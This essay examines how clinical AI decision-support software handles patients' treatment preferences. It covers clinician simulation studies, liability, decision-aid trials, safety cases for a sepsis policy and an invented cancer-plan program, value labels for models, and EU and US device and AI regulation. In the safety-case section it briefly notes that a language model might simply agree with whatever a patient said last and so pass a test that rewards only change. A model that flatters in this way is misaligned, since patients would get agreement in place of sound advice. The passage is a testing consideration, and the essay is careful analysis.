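The Shared CAIRE project in York and Bradford came closer to a real consultation. The team compared six ways of dividing the work between clinician and software (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025, *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’*).

| Model | What the software does | What the clinician does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Traditional | Nothing | Decides with the patient |
| 2. Prevalent | Gives a recommendation | Talks to the patient, then accepts or replaces it |
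| 3. No recommendation | Highlights useful information, such as risks | Decides with the patient |
| 4. Recommendation with information | Does both | Decides with the patient |
| 5. Conversational, for efficiency | Talks to the patient and agrees on a decision | Signs it off or arranges a consultation |
| 6. Conversational, for quality | Talks to the patient, then passes on the conversation and a recommendation | Talks to the patient and decides |

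Twenty-one clinicians each worked through three mock cases with actors as patients. Diabetes specialists decided whether a patient should start insulin, and obstetricians decided whether to advise a caesarean. The software was a mock-up that showed recommendations the team had written in advance. In each specialty, one recommendation agreed with clinical guidance, one conflicted with it, and one oversimplified an ambiguous case by presenting only one of the reasonable treatments.

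Clinicians generally preferred model 3. Many liked having risk figures that they could not remember exactly and could show to the patient. They were much less happy with recommendations, partly because they could not tell whether the software had considered what the patient wanted. One clinician complained that the recommendation for an obstetric patient "didn’t account for her mental health and her trauma from the last delivery", which the clinician thought was an important reason for choosing one kind of delivery over another.

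So clinicians can notice when a preference is missing, but those in the simulations found it harder to act on this. Several said that disagreeing with the software made them doubt themselves, and one said, "I did feel slightly under pressure to make a decision to start insulin". Without the software, that clinician would probably have continued with changes to the patient's lifestyle. In a survey of 929 doctors by the Alan Turing Institute, 54% said they would be confident ignoring an AI recommendation they disagreed with. The simulations suggest that this is harder with a patient present than the survey answers imply.

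Even so, independent clinicians who read the transcripts agreed with the outcome 73% of the time and thought only 10% of the consultations fell below expectations. However, they were judging clinical quality, and they could see only the wishes that the patient had a chance to express.

Each clinician in the study tried at most three of the six models, so the preference for model 3 rests on few direct comparisons. The evidence for it comes from interviews about what clinicians liked, and the team did not measure whether patients got the treatment that suited them. Model 3 also does not by itself solve the problem of patients' values being left out, because somebody still chooses which information to highlight. One obstetrician who used it found the figures helpful but said they did not change the fact that the woman wanted a caesarean because of her earlier experience.

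### Who takes the blame

Every clinician in the study believed they would be liable if a patient came to harm, whatever the software had recommended. Lawton and colleagues think this is broadly correct under current law, and they call the result a liability sink. A clinician who has the final say over an AI recommendation can be blamed instead of the developers and managers whose earlier choices contributed to the harm.

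A clinician who follows a bad recommendation is liable for the result. One who rejects a recommendation has to justify that decision in court if the patient does badly. Lawton and colleagues cite research in which jurors found it more reasonable for a clinician to accept an AI's advice than to reject it, even when the advice was unusual. Following the software may therefore be the safest legal course for the clinician, which is a form of defensive medicine.

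Patients with unusual preferences most need a doctor to depart from the algorithm's ranking of treatments. Suppose the software recommends insulin, but the patient understands the risks and would rather try a strict diet for three months. If he then becomes seriously ill, the doctor will have a recommendation on file that she did not follow. She can partly protect herself by recording his reasons, and a legal duty to discuss alternatives also helps the patient. But discussing alternatives and recording reasons takes more effort than agreeing with the software.

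The project's main recommendation is that software should give clinicians information, not recommendations, until product liability law changes so that developers can share responsibility for the advice. Developers should also train clinicians to use each tool, including its built-in decision thresholds. Lawton and colleagues want official guidance to say that clinicians need not defer to the software or treat it like a senior colleague. They ask developers to design the software with clinicians and to limit how much it shows, since users found the long chat transcripts in model 6 tiresome. Hospitals should watch for information tools that become recommenders in practice, for example when a protocol attaches a fixed treatment to a risk score.

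The team's advice on disclosure is more questionable. In 41 of the 53 consultations with actors, the clinician did not mention the AI. Most of the actors did not mind, though a few wondered what else the clinician had not told them. The team concludes that clinicians should normally use their own judgement about whether to tell patients, as they do with other tools, although some critical situations would require disclosure. This seems fine for a risk calculator but is harder to defend for a recommendation with a built-in goal, because a patient cannot object to a ranking by survival if she does not know about it. A doctor could explain the goal in one sentence, such as "The program suggests insulin, but its advice is based only on your blood sugar."

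### Starting from the options

A decision aid avoids some of these problems because it presents the options and lets the patient rank them. It typically lists the reasonable options, including no treatment, with the chances of good and bad outcomes for each. Many aids also include an exercise in which patients say how much each outcome matters to them. Older aids give average risks from published studies, while AI-enabled aids give predictions for the individual. This is a good use of machine learning because the accuracy of a prediction does not depend on anyone's values.

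Researchers have several ways of measuring whether such an aid works. The Decisional Conflict Scale has 16 statements about how certain, informed and supported the patient feels, and how clear she is about what matters to her. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a high score means a lot of conflict. For Observer OPTION-5, somebody watches or listens to the consultation and rates the clinician from 0 to 4 on each of five things:

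- saying that there is a choice to make
- offering to support the patient in making it
- explaining the options
- asking for the patient's preferences
- using those preferences in the decision

Researchers usually convert the total to a scale from 0 to 100. The third measure is value-congruence, which Debrabander and Mertes recommend. Researchers ask patients what matters to them, work out which treatment best fits each patient's answers, and check whether the patient received it.

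Each of these measures can mislead. A patient who hears that the computer is certain may feel no conflict, and so score very well on the first scale even if the consultation was paternalistic. A clinician can do everything on the OPTION-5 list and the patient may still get a treatment that does not suit them. Value-congruence comes closest to measuring what we want to know, but like the accuracy of a preference predictor, it can be high simply because most patients want the same thing. Researchers should therefore report it separately for patients with less common preferences. They should also ask about values before the consultation, because people tend to adjust their stated values to fit a choice they have already made.

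Ordinary decision aids do fairly well on these measures. A Cochrane review by Stacey and colleagues (2024), *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, included 209 trials. Most of the aids involved no AI. In the 21 trials that measured whether patients made an informed choice that matched their values, those who used an aid were about 1.75 times as likely to do so as those with usual care. Patients who used aids also knew more about their options and felt less conflict about the decision from being uninformed or unclear about their values.

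*Comparison of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Patient Decision Aid vs Educational Material* (Jayakumar and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known trial of an AI-enabled aid. It included 129 adults with knee osteoarthritis who were considering knee replacement. Sixty-nine used an aid that combined education, questions about their preferences, and a personal prediction of their results after surgery, which drew on their own reports of pain and function. The other 60 received educational material and usual care.

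| Outcome | AI-enabled aid | Education only | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision quality (0–100) | 20 points higher | – | Yes (95% interval 14 to 26) |
| Below-median rating of how well the clinician involved them | 12% | 47% | Yes |
| Below-median satisfaction | 14% | 33% | Yes |
| Knee function after 4–6 months (0–100) | 4.9 points higher | – | Yes (95% interval 0.8 to 9.0) |
| Treatment agreed with the patient's preference | 84% | 73% | No |
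| Had a knee replacement | 23% | 12% | No |

The aid clearly improved patients' understanding and their experience of the consultation, and it did not make consultations significantly longer. The results for the outcome that matters most here, whether people got the treatment they preferred, favoured the aid but could easily be due to chance. The gain in knee function was small, and some of it may have come from the extra operations in the aid group. The comparison group had neither the preference exercise nor the personal predictions, so we cannot tell which of the two helped, or whether average risks would have worked as well as the AI's. A trial could test the second question by giving everyone the same aid and varying only whether the risks shown were averages or the AI's predictions.

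Newer research has not changed the situation much. In a review of AI in medicine, Levi (2026) thinks AI could help patients take a larger part in decisions, but describes robust and useful decision support for medical advice as "still in its infancy".

### When sharing the decision is difficult

The Cochrane review suggests that lack of time, the usual objection, is less of a problem than many doctors fear. Consultations were about a minute and a half longer when patients used an aid during the appointment, and no longer on average when they used it beforehand. But researchers had designed and tested each of these aids for a single decision. A patient with heart failure, diabetes and cancer may face a dozen connected decisions, and a separate questionnaire for each would be the form-filling that Muralidharan and colleagues warn about.

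Reading is another barrier. Patients who struggle with text or percentages, or who speak another language, are likely to get less out of an aid, and doctors may already know least about their preferences. If only confident readers complete the preference questions, a value-flexible system will use the default for everyone else. Spoken versions, pictures and interpreters can help. A nurse can also ask two or three of the questions aloud, although this uses up some of the time the software was supposed to save.

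In an emergency there may be no conversation about treatment, and it is reasonable to treat first unless there is evidence of earlier wishes. But intensive care often lasts days or weeks, and doctors can ask the patient or family about limits and goals after the first hours. If the software keeps recommending escalation based on the same survival goal throughout the stay, someone has to remember to ask them.

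Finally, some patients want the doctor to decide. They may be frightened, exhausted or convinced that the doctor knows better, and forcing them to choose would also be disrespectful. The doctor in the thirty-years example does nothing wrong if the patient has asked him to choose, but he can only choose well for her if he knows what she cares about. Her request doesn't give him permission to replace her priorities with IBM's. A doctor in this position might ask the patient one question, such as what she is most afraid of losing, before looking at the software's list.

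## Safety cases for treatment advice that must respect preferences

A doctor who asks what the patient is most afraid of losing can correct a treatment ranking that ignored it, but a hospital that buys the software cannot count on every doctor to ask. Engineers who build aircraft or oil platforms list what could go wrong, design against it, and write down why they think the design works, rather than relying on the operator to catch every fault. This method helps a patient with unusual priorities only if someone lists advice that conflicts with what she wants as one of the things that could go wrong.

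### Is unwanted treatment a safety failure?

Makers of medical devices, including software, usually manage risk according to an international standard, ISO 14971. Its 2019 edition defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. It defines benefit as a positive effect on a person's health, on the management of patients or on public health. A note to that definition gives the patient's quality of life as an example, but the definition of harm doesn't mention quality of life.

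A manufacturer must estimate the risk from each hazard, reduce it where necessary, and check that the reduction works. It mainly considers benefits afterwards, when it argues that the remaining risks are worth taking. If a program extends life but harms continence, its developer could describe that harm as a slightly smaller benefit instead of a hazard, and would then have no risk to control.

Incontinence is damage to health in the ordinary sense, so a careful developer would list it as a harm anyway. A mismatch between the advice and the patient's preference can also be treated as a hazard, though this is less obvious. In the invented choice for pelvic cancer, plan A has 80% survival and 40% incontinence, and plan B has 76% and 8%. Giving plan A to 100 patients who would have preferred plan B leaves 32 more of them incontinent, and giving plan B to 100 patients who would have preferred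 plan A leads to 4 more deaths. In both cases, the damage to health comes from giving people a treatment that suits somebody else. This looks similar to a surgeon operating flawlessly on the wrong patient, which is still a safety incident. Calling the mismatch a hazard also means that the developer must control it, test the control and watch for failures after release.

However, a patient can be wronged without being injured. A doctor who has known his patient for thirty years may choose the right treatment, but if he decides for her, she has still lost her say. Risk managers also have to rate the severity of each harm. The severity of incontinence depends on the patient, so an average rating would again weight outcomes by average preferences instead of the individual's. And while risk managers try to lower risk, some patients want to take more of it for a small chance of long survival. Software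 that followed these patients' choices could look less safe than software that overrode them. These problems favour a separate ethical argument.

A developer can avoid the averaging problem by rating severity for the patients who mind the outcome most. A patient's loss of a say in the decision, or wish to take risks, is harder to fit into a list of injuries. It would be sensible to treat advice against a stated preference as a hazard when it can lead to a bodily outcome that the patient would have avoided. A separate argument would cover the patient's right to take part in the decision.

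### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It divides that claim into smaller ones until each is supported by a test result or other evidence. Accidents have done much to spread the practice. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) describes how Britain's offshore industry formally adopted safety cases after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform.

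Writing a safety case also helps to expose unstated assumptions, according to the Health Foundation, a British charity quoted by Habli and colleagues. Giving incontinence a weight of zero is one such assumption. A developer who has to write "we assume that no patient would give up any chance of survival to stay continent" might well reconsider.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a six-stage method for building the safety case for a machine-learning component. Each stage ends with a written argument.

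1. **Scoping.** Engineers have already analysed the hazards of the whole system and written safety requirements for it. The team now decides which of these apply to the machine-learning component, taking account of where people will use it and how closely a clinician will check its output.
2. **Safety requirements.** The team translates them into something measurable. For software that looks for cancer on X-rays, this might be the share of cancers it must find and the share of false alarms it may raise. Experts or simulations then check whether a model that met these figures would be safe.
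3. **Data management.** The team specifies what makes the data relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough. Hawkins and colleagues mention a model for detecting acute kidney failure whose training data came overwhelmingly from men (93.6%), a gap that a requirement for balance should have prevented.
4. **Model learning.** The team trains several models, tests them and selects one. Often no model is best at everything, so somebody has to choose between different kinds of error.
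5. **Verification.** Testers who are independent of the developers try the model on data that the developers have not seen. They can also prove some of its properties mathematically.
6. **Deployment.** The team builds the model into the larger system and tests the two together.

A failure at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which presents a safety case for a car's pedestrian emergency braking system, reports that the process produces 34 pieces of evidence.

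Hawkins and colleagues recognise that machine learning changes who makes value judgements. A clinician can decide case by case how much risk is tolerable, but developers have to set a threshold in advance for the software to act on. They suggest that developers and experts work out these thresholds together, with users' views as one possible source. Their method would allow thresholds to vary with the patient but does not require it.

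The main weakness of AMLAS for patients' preferences is that it assumes the whole-system safety requirements the team receives at the scoping stage are correct, and leaves the proof to the wider safety case. Later stages may reveal new ways for the model to fail, which the team must report to the people who analyse hazards. But a test for overdoses is unlikely to reveal that the patient wanted no drug at all. If nobody has listed that problem at the start, all 34 pieces of evidence can be in order without any of them addressing it.

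### Retraining the AI Clinician

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, applied parts of AMLAS to the AI Clinician, the sepsis policy whose only training signal was survival. They defined four hazards from expert opinion and published research, then looked for them at 984,269 decision points in an intensive-care database. Two of the definitions use central venous pressure, a rough guide to how much fluid is in the patient's body.

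| Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | How often doctors made it |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 15,630 of 29,089 (54%) |
| High blood pressure | Highest dose of vasopressor | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| Low blood pressure and low central venous pressure | No fluid | 356 of 661 (54%) |
| Normal blood pressure, much accumulated fluid and high central venous pressure | Highest dose of fluid | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

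Doctors made 21,489 unsafe decisions in all, or 2.2% of their decisions. The rows add up to 1,000 more, presumably because some decisions fit two definitions. The original AI Clinician would have made 20,079 unsafe decisions. Its rate was lower than the doctors' for every hazard except the third, where the difference was not statistically significant.

The team then retrained the policy with a penalty of 30 points for each unsafe decision, which they chose by trial and error. The retrained policy would have made 18,929 unsafe decisions, 12% fewer than the doctors. Most of that improvement came from the original policy, which would have made 20,079. Retraining cut that number by 1,150, or just under 6%.

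A penalty discourages a decision without forbidding it. If survival still earned +100 and death −100, as in the original system, a 30-point penalty cancelled out a 15-percentage-point gain in the chance of survival (30/200). The retrained policy would therefore still choose a dose labelled unsafe if the dose appeared from the records to raise the chance of survival by more than that. This may be reasonable for a blood pressure limit that experts disagree about, but a patient's refusal should rule the treatment out, just as exceeding the absolute dose limit for the spinal cord rules out a radiotherapy plan.

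Festor and colleagues conclude that the retraining improved safety without substantially reducing performance. They estimated the value of the retrained policy at 90, compared with 99.5 for the original and 0 for the doctors, and note that the penalties themselves would lower the score. These figures are hard to believe as forecasts. With rewards of ±100, a value of 0 would mean that half the doctors' patients died, whereas Habli and colleagues put 90-day mortality at around 20%.

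All four hazards involve giving too little or too much of a drug. The team also names other hazards that a finished system should cover, such as giving a large amount of fluid to a patient with heart failure, but these also concern the body's response to the dose. None of these hazards concerns what the patient wants from treatment or wants to avoid. Two policies could therefore have the same number of unsafe decisions even if one respected patients' limits on treatment and the other overrode them.

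The safety work could have made this problem worse. Suppose a dying patient has declined vasopressors, so her doctors let her blood pressure fall. In the data, their decision matches the first hazard in the table, and the retraining penalises it. Festor and colleagues tried to exclude patients near the end of life whose low blood pressure doctors had left untreated, but they acknowledge that some probably remained in the data. They say these patients would have inflated the count of unsafe decisions and distorted what the model learned.

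Nobody knows how many such patients there were. The first hazard accounts for 15,630 of the doctors' 21,489 unsafe decisions, but these were more common in less severely ill patients. Doctors may mostly have been tolerating low blood pressure in people who were otherwise fairly well. Even so, the safer, retrained policy recommended low doses of vasopressor more often than the original did, so it would more often have given the wrong advice for a patient who had refused vasopressors.

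### Extending the argument to ethics

Porter and colleagues want to use the same kind of structured argument to show that a system is ethically acceptable. They regard safety as part of ethics, so they would not have to choose between the two ways of treating a preference mismatch. Their template, PRAISE, covers injuries under the principle of avoiding unjustified harm, and patients' loss of say in their treatment under respect for autonomy.

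The top claim in PRAISE is that using the system for a stated purpose in a stated setting will be ethically acceptable, meaning that the people affected could not reasonably reject the decision to use it. Only reasonable objections count, because almost any decision will draw some objection.

To support the claim, the developer draws up three tables. The first records which groups benefit and how. The second records who bears the remaining risks, including psychological harm and loss of privacy. The third records whose autonomy the system restricts, for instance by nudging people into choices they would not otherwise make. In a final argument about justice, the developer compares the tables to assess whether benefits, risks and restrictions fall fairly on the groups. The developer must also give enough information about the software, and about the human decisions behind it, for others to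 check the argument.

For example, a program might choose between plans A and B by survival alone. The benefits table would include patients who put survival first, and perhaps a hospital that saves time. The autonomy table would include patients who would rather stay continent but never hear about plan B. These patients could reasonably reject the program, because telling them about plan B would take almost no effort. The ethical argument would therefore fail even if the program predicted survival perfectly.

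Porter and colleagues intend the people affected by a system to help write and validate its safety case, which engineers, operators and regulators could use to defend or challenge the system. Patients who had lived with incontinence would be much more likely than a software team to notice that the autonomy table was incomplete. But somebody still has to judge which objections are reasonable, and a developer who does so has an obvious conflict of interest.

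Porter and colleagues illustrate the PRAISE template with an imaginary robo-taxi service, so their paper provides no evidence that it would improve medical software. They discuss Munn's criticism that ethical principles for AI are meaningless, isolated from engineers' daily work, and toothless. The template explains its terms and bases its argument on concrete evidence about data and testing, which is a fair answer to much of this criticism. However, the template has no power to stop a product, and Porter and colleagues expect regulators to provide that power as they build ethical requirements into guidance and approval.

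### Labels for a model's values

In *The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI*, a 2026 paper in *NEJM AI*, Isaac Kohane and colleagues propose the simpler step of giving each clinical AI tool a "Values In the Model" label that discloses the priorities behind its advice. Some tools may prioritise saving money, while others prioritise patient autonomy or aggressive treatment, according to the University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*

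One of the paper's examples is a 60-year-old man with lower back pain. A system shaped by a hospital that earns money from each procedure suggests a scan to rule out rare but serious disease. An insurer's system suggests waiting and trying physical therapy. A doctor could defend either recommendation, so the man could not tell from the advice alone whose interests had influenced it.

For the label, developers would declare any viewpoint they had built in, such as a preference for the hospital's own services, and testers would add results from a large library of cases in which values conflict. Clinicians, patients, insurers, ethicists and others would answer the same cases, so the label could show, for example, that a model's answers usually match those of most insurers and conflict with those of most patients. It would also separate judgements about money and resources from judgements about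 an individual's care.

The cases would not need a correct answer. In one, a young woman in hospital with heart complications from anorexia refuses food supplements, and the question is whether to feed her by tube against her will. Of the clinicians who answered, 47% put her autonomy first and 53% put preventing harm first. Fourteen language models also disagreed with one another. A label could show which value a model tends to put first without marking that choice as wrong.

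It is unclear who would do the checking. According to Basu, the proposal concludes that no existing organisation combines the necessary expertise in AI, medicine and ethics. The idea came out of RAISE, a project on responsible AI in health care. Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business AWS, Palantir and others supported its 2025 conference, according to the HMS Center for Bioethics at Harvard. Companies that sell AI or computing to hospitals should not also control the tests, though their sponsorship does not discredit the proposal. The body in charge would need to replace the test cases regularly, because well-known tests tend to end up in developers' training data.

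Labelling a model's values is also difficult because values are hard to measure. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, the latest version of the VALUEPRISM study, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 110 candidate cases and rejected 60. When other physicians later tagged which ethical principles each option promoted or violated, pairs of them agreed on only 59% of the tags. Most disagreements were about whether a principle was involved at all, not whether the option promoted or violated it. A label could fairly safely include how close a model is to physicians, but not how it ranks the four principles, since that ranking changed with the new tags.

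One label per model would not be enough either. In Basu's small experiment, GPT-5.2 rated its own default advice at 4 out of 5 for aggressiveness in the heart case and 3 in the cancer case. A hospital that chose the model for its cancer clinic might get more aggressive advice than it expected in cardiology.

Even an accurate label describes only a general tendency. A hospital could use it to decide which product to buy, and a doctor could learn from it that the ranking favours survival, but neither could tell from it whether a particular recommendation suits a particular patient. That depends on how the software handles the patient's preferences, which a safety case can test.

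### An illustration: one hazard and five requirements

The following fragment of a safety case uses an invented program and invented pass marks for illustration. The program advises patients with pelvic cancer on whether to choose plan A or plan B. Its objective gives incontinence a weight *w*, and the plans tie at *w* = 0.125.

The hazard is that the program's advice conflicts with a preference that the patient has stated, in a preference-sensitive decision. It could have several causes:

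- The patient told a nurse what she wanted, and nobody entered it.
- The program has her answer but gives it no weight.
- The program misunderstands her, for instance by reading "I don't want to be a burden" as a refusal of treatment.
- She has changed her mind since she answered.
- The program filled a gap with a default and then treated it as her answer.

Relying on the doctor to notice the problem is a weak control for all five. Habli and colleagues explain that if doctors work out their own recommendation each time, the software adds little, and if they don't, they are accepting its advice blindly. Relying on the doctor also makes the doctor part of the system, so nobody can assure the software in isolation. The requirements below therefore apply mostly to the program.

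| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| Ask about the patient's preference before ranking the plans | In 200 consultations, the program has a recorded answer before it shows a ranking in at least 95% |
| Show the alternatives | In 200 test cases, the screen always shows plan A, plan B and no treatment, with the predicted outcomes of each |
| Change the ranking when the preference should change it | In 200 pairs of records that differ only in the preference, the program ranks the right plan first in both records of at least 95% of pairs |
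| Abstain when the preference is unknown and the ranking depends on it | Testers delete the preference from 200 records, and the program gives no recommendation in at least 95% |
| Monitor patients after release | Every six months, the hospital reports patients' continence scores and the share who regret their treatment, and investigates if regret exceeds 15% |

A program could pass every one of these tests and still fail its patients.

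A busy clinic can reach 95% completion on preference questions if staff choose the middle answer for patients, but the program will then treat staff guesses as patients' wishes. A better test would have an interviewer ask a sample of the same patients again, with the chances worded differently, and count how many answers fall on the same side of the tie point as before. Testers should report the results separately for patients on each side, so that accurate answers for a common preference don't hide mistakes about a rarer one.

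A treatment-planning system may show three options on a screen that only the doctor sees, with one in green at the top, while the patient hears only one recommendation. To find out whether patients learn about the alternatives, testers would have to ask them after the consultation what else they could have chosen and why someone might choose it.

If the developer tests only extreme preferences, the tests can miss an error in where the ranking changes. Suppose the program switches to plan B at *w* = 0.25 instead of 0.125. It will pass every test pair that compares *w* = 0 with *w* = 0.5, but give the wrong advice to every patient whose *w* is between 0.125 and 0.25. A patient with *w* = 0.20 would get plan A, which scores 0.720 for her, although plan B scores 0.744. The test set therefore needs cases just above and just below the tie at *w* = 0.125.

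The test also needs cases where the ranking should stay the same. A language model that agrees with whatever the patient said last would do very well on a test that rewards only change. Testers could include plan C, which has 80% survival and 8% incontinence, and check that the program always ranks it first, whatever weight the patient puts on incontinence.

A program that abstains from recommending a plan could still list plan A first, which many readers would take as a recommendation. Listing the plans in random order would help. Staff may also learn that any entry in the preference field makes the program produce a recommendation, so the hospital should check how often staff fill in the field within seconds of an abstention.

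Developers should not expect a general-purpose language model to abstain unprompted. When Chandak and colleagues removed the instruction to choose and left models free to decline, about 99% of responses still recommended one of the two options. The result shows that the models rarely decline to choose between two reasonable treatments, a tendency this requirement would have to overcome. It does not show that they ignore missing preferences, because the cases stated the patient's wishes.

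Monitoring regret by survey can miss a problem because the patients who do worst may be the least likely to reply. Suppose 160 patients received a plan that suited them and 16 of them regret it, while 40 received a plan that did not suit them and 20 regret it. The true rate of regret is 36 in 200, or 18%, which should trigger an investigation. If 75% of the first group and 30% of the second reply, and regret does not affect who replies within each group, the hospital receives 132 answers, 18 of which express regret. That rate is under 14%, which is too low to trigger an investigation.

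Measuring regret also misses patients who never learned that they had a choice, since they have nothing to compare their treatment with. Continence scores would be excellent under a program that gave everyone plan B, even though many of its patients would have preferred a better chance of survival. The hospital should therefore compare each patient's recorded preference with the treatment she received, which it can do whether or not she answers a questionnaire.

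The safety case needs updating when treatments change. Habli and colleagues argue that a fixed safety case cannot keep up with changing clinical practice, or with the ways software changes the practice around it. Suppose surgeons reduce the risk of incontinence under plan A from 40% to 20%. Moving from plan A to plan B still lowers survival by 4 percentage points but now lowers the risk of incontinence by only 12 points, so the tie point rises from 0.125 to 0.33. A patient with *w* = 0.30, for whom plan B was the correct answer in the original tests, should now receive plan A. A program with the old outcome figures would still pass those tests, so the hospital has to revise the expected answers before rerunning the tests.

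## What regulators and consent law require

Developers have to run the tests in that hypothetical safety case only if a law, a regulator or a customer requires them. The main laws on medical devices and AI in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom let developers use quality of life as evidence that a product helps patients on average, but as of October 2026, none of them requires software to take the preferences of the patient being treated as an input. Consent law protects those preferences, but it puts the duty on the doctor.

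### Clinical benefit in the European Union

Software with a medical purpose can be sold in the EU only if it complies with *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation. The manufacturer must conduct a clinical evaluation, collecting and assessing data on whether the device is safe and delivers its intended benefits. A clinical benefit is a positive impact on a person's health, expressed as a "meaningful, measurable, patient-relevant" outcome, or a positive impact on patient management or public health.

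Better continence and longer survival would both qualify as benefits. The manufacturer decides which to claim, and the outcome only has to matter to patients in general.

Suppose a hospital gives plan B to all its patients with pelvic cancer, and new software moves them all to plan A. Survival, the outcome the manufacturer chose to measure, rises from 76% to 80%, which is a measurable, patient-relevant benefit. But with the same mix of patients as in the earlier example, the mean score falls from 0.748 to 0.740, so patients are on average slightly worse off by their own standards.

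The regulation offers some protection against this, because side effects must be acceptable when weighed against the benefits. Software that informs treatment decisions also usually needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to check devices. A good assessor would ask about a 40% rate of incontinence. But the assessor approves a product for a group of patients before anyone knows who those patients will be, and can accept a trade-off that many of them would reject.

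Advice that goes against a patient's wishes may not be detected after release either. Manufacturers must report serious incidents, and an incident means a malfunction, a decline in performance, an undesirable side effect or inadequate information from the manufacturer. A program that recommends plan A to everyone is working as designed. A patient could argue that the manufacturer gave inadequate information by not disclosing that the program ignores continence, but it is far from certain that anyone would report this as an incident.

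Some treatment advice is not subject to most of these rules. General-purpose software is not a medical device even when a hospital uses it, so the regulation does not cover a chatbot that nobody markets for medical use. A hospital that builds software for its own patients is exempt from many of the requirements if it can show, among other things, that no equivalent product on the market meets their needs. The regulation defines informed consent only for people taking part in a clinical investigation of a device.

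### The AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems. According to *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, an analysis by the law firm Taylor Wessing, a medical device that uses AI is high-risk if a notified body has to assess it, which is the case for the vast majority of such devices.

Under Article 9, the developer must identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and reduce them to an acceptable level. Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee the system effectively. A doctor should be able to understand its limits, guard against over-relying on it, and disregard or reverse its output.

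Neither article mentions patients' preferences, but the reference to fundamental rights could matter because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects free and informed consent in medicine. A developer could therefore have to treat a ranking that hides a reasonable treatment as a risk to that right, even if nobody is injured. This reading of the Act is plausible, but no court has confirmed it. Even under this reading, the developer would not have to collect preferences, since a warning to the doctor or a full list of options might reduce the risk enough.

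The oversight duty helps only if the doctor knows what to look for. A doctor who can override plan A with one click has no reason to do so if the screen shows no information about continence.

Patients get little from the Act. It requires organisations to tell people when certain high-risk systems help to make decisions about them, and gives those people a right to an explanation. Both rights apply to a list of sensitive uses that includes emergency triage. Software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device is not on that list, so the Act doesn't entitle a cancer patient to know that a program ranked her treatments.

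None of the high-risk duties applies to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), signed on 8 July 2026 and now in force, postponed the date for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Lawmakers attributed the delay to a lack of technical standards and of national authorities to enforce the rules. Software already on the market by the new date need not meet the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, and this deadline may cover many products sold to public hospitals.

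Manufacturers had wanted more than a delay. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the industry association MedTech Europe complains that machinery got an exemption and medical devices did not. The European Commission can now lift individual AI Act duties where device law already gives equivalent protection. Its proposed revision of the device regulation, dated 16 December 2025, would also limit how far the AI Act applies to devices. The law firm Taylor Wessing expects that revision to decide the matter, but another firm, Gleiss Lutz, wrote after the May 2026 deal that the broad exemption would not go ahead.

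The outcome may matter less to developers than the lobbying suggests. *Artificial intelligence Council Parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules*, from Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, argues that the AI Act's requirements would otherwise have moved into device law. The effect on patients' preferences would have depended largely on whether the protection of fundamental rights moved with them, because device law mostly covers health and safety.

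### Which software American device law leaves out

In the United States, a large share of treatment advice is not a medical device at all. Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition in 2016, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's guidance on how it reads that exclusion. The FDA issued the new version on 6 January 2026, without seeking public comment, and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript, gives the four conditions that software must meet to escape regulation:

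1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The conditions are law, but the FDA's guidance interpreting them is not binding. Applying the guidance to the kinds of software in earlier sections gives roughly these results.

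| Software | Probable status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Radiotherapy planner | Device | Analyses scans and produces the treatment plan |
| Sepsis dosing policy | Device | Gives specific doses for urgent decisions |
| Ranked list of cancer drugs | Not a device | The doctor can choose, provided the basis of the ranking is visible |
| Program that names one antibiotic | FDA would not enforce the device rules | Applies if only one drug is clinically appropriate |
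| Program designed to give patients treatment advice | Device | Its user is not a health professional |

The FDA's example of software that ranks cancer drugs resembles Watson for Oncology. The software takes the patient's diagnosis and demographic details, but not their preferences, then searches a database of clinical studies and ranks the approved drugs. The FDA does not regulate it if the doctor can see the studies, how strong they are and the basis of the ranking. A developer could therefore rank the drugs by survival alone and, if the software made this clear to the doctor, the FDA would not review the product before doctors used it.

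Another example does include preferences. It describes a program that drafts a treatment plan for someone with cognitive impairment and uses the patient's diagnosis, other illnesses, age, sex and "patient preferences". The FDA would not enforce the device rules against this program with or without the preferences, so the example does not require them.

Two other parts of the guidance could support a stricter reading. A program that gives a single treatment instruction normally fails the third condition, and the FDA makes an exception only where one option is clinically appropriate. In a preference-sensitive decision, at least two options are. Software that names only plan A should therefore count as a device, while software that lists plan A above plan B could escape. This is a sensible distinction, but the FDA applies it loosely. One example of acceptable single recommendations is a program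 that sends people with chronic back pain either to conservative treatment or to a surgical specialist, a choice on which patients may well differ. (A referral is not yet an operation, so the patient can still decline.)

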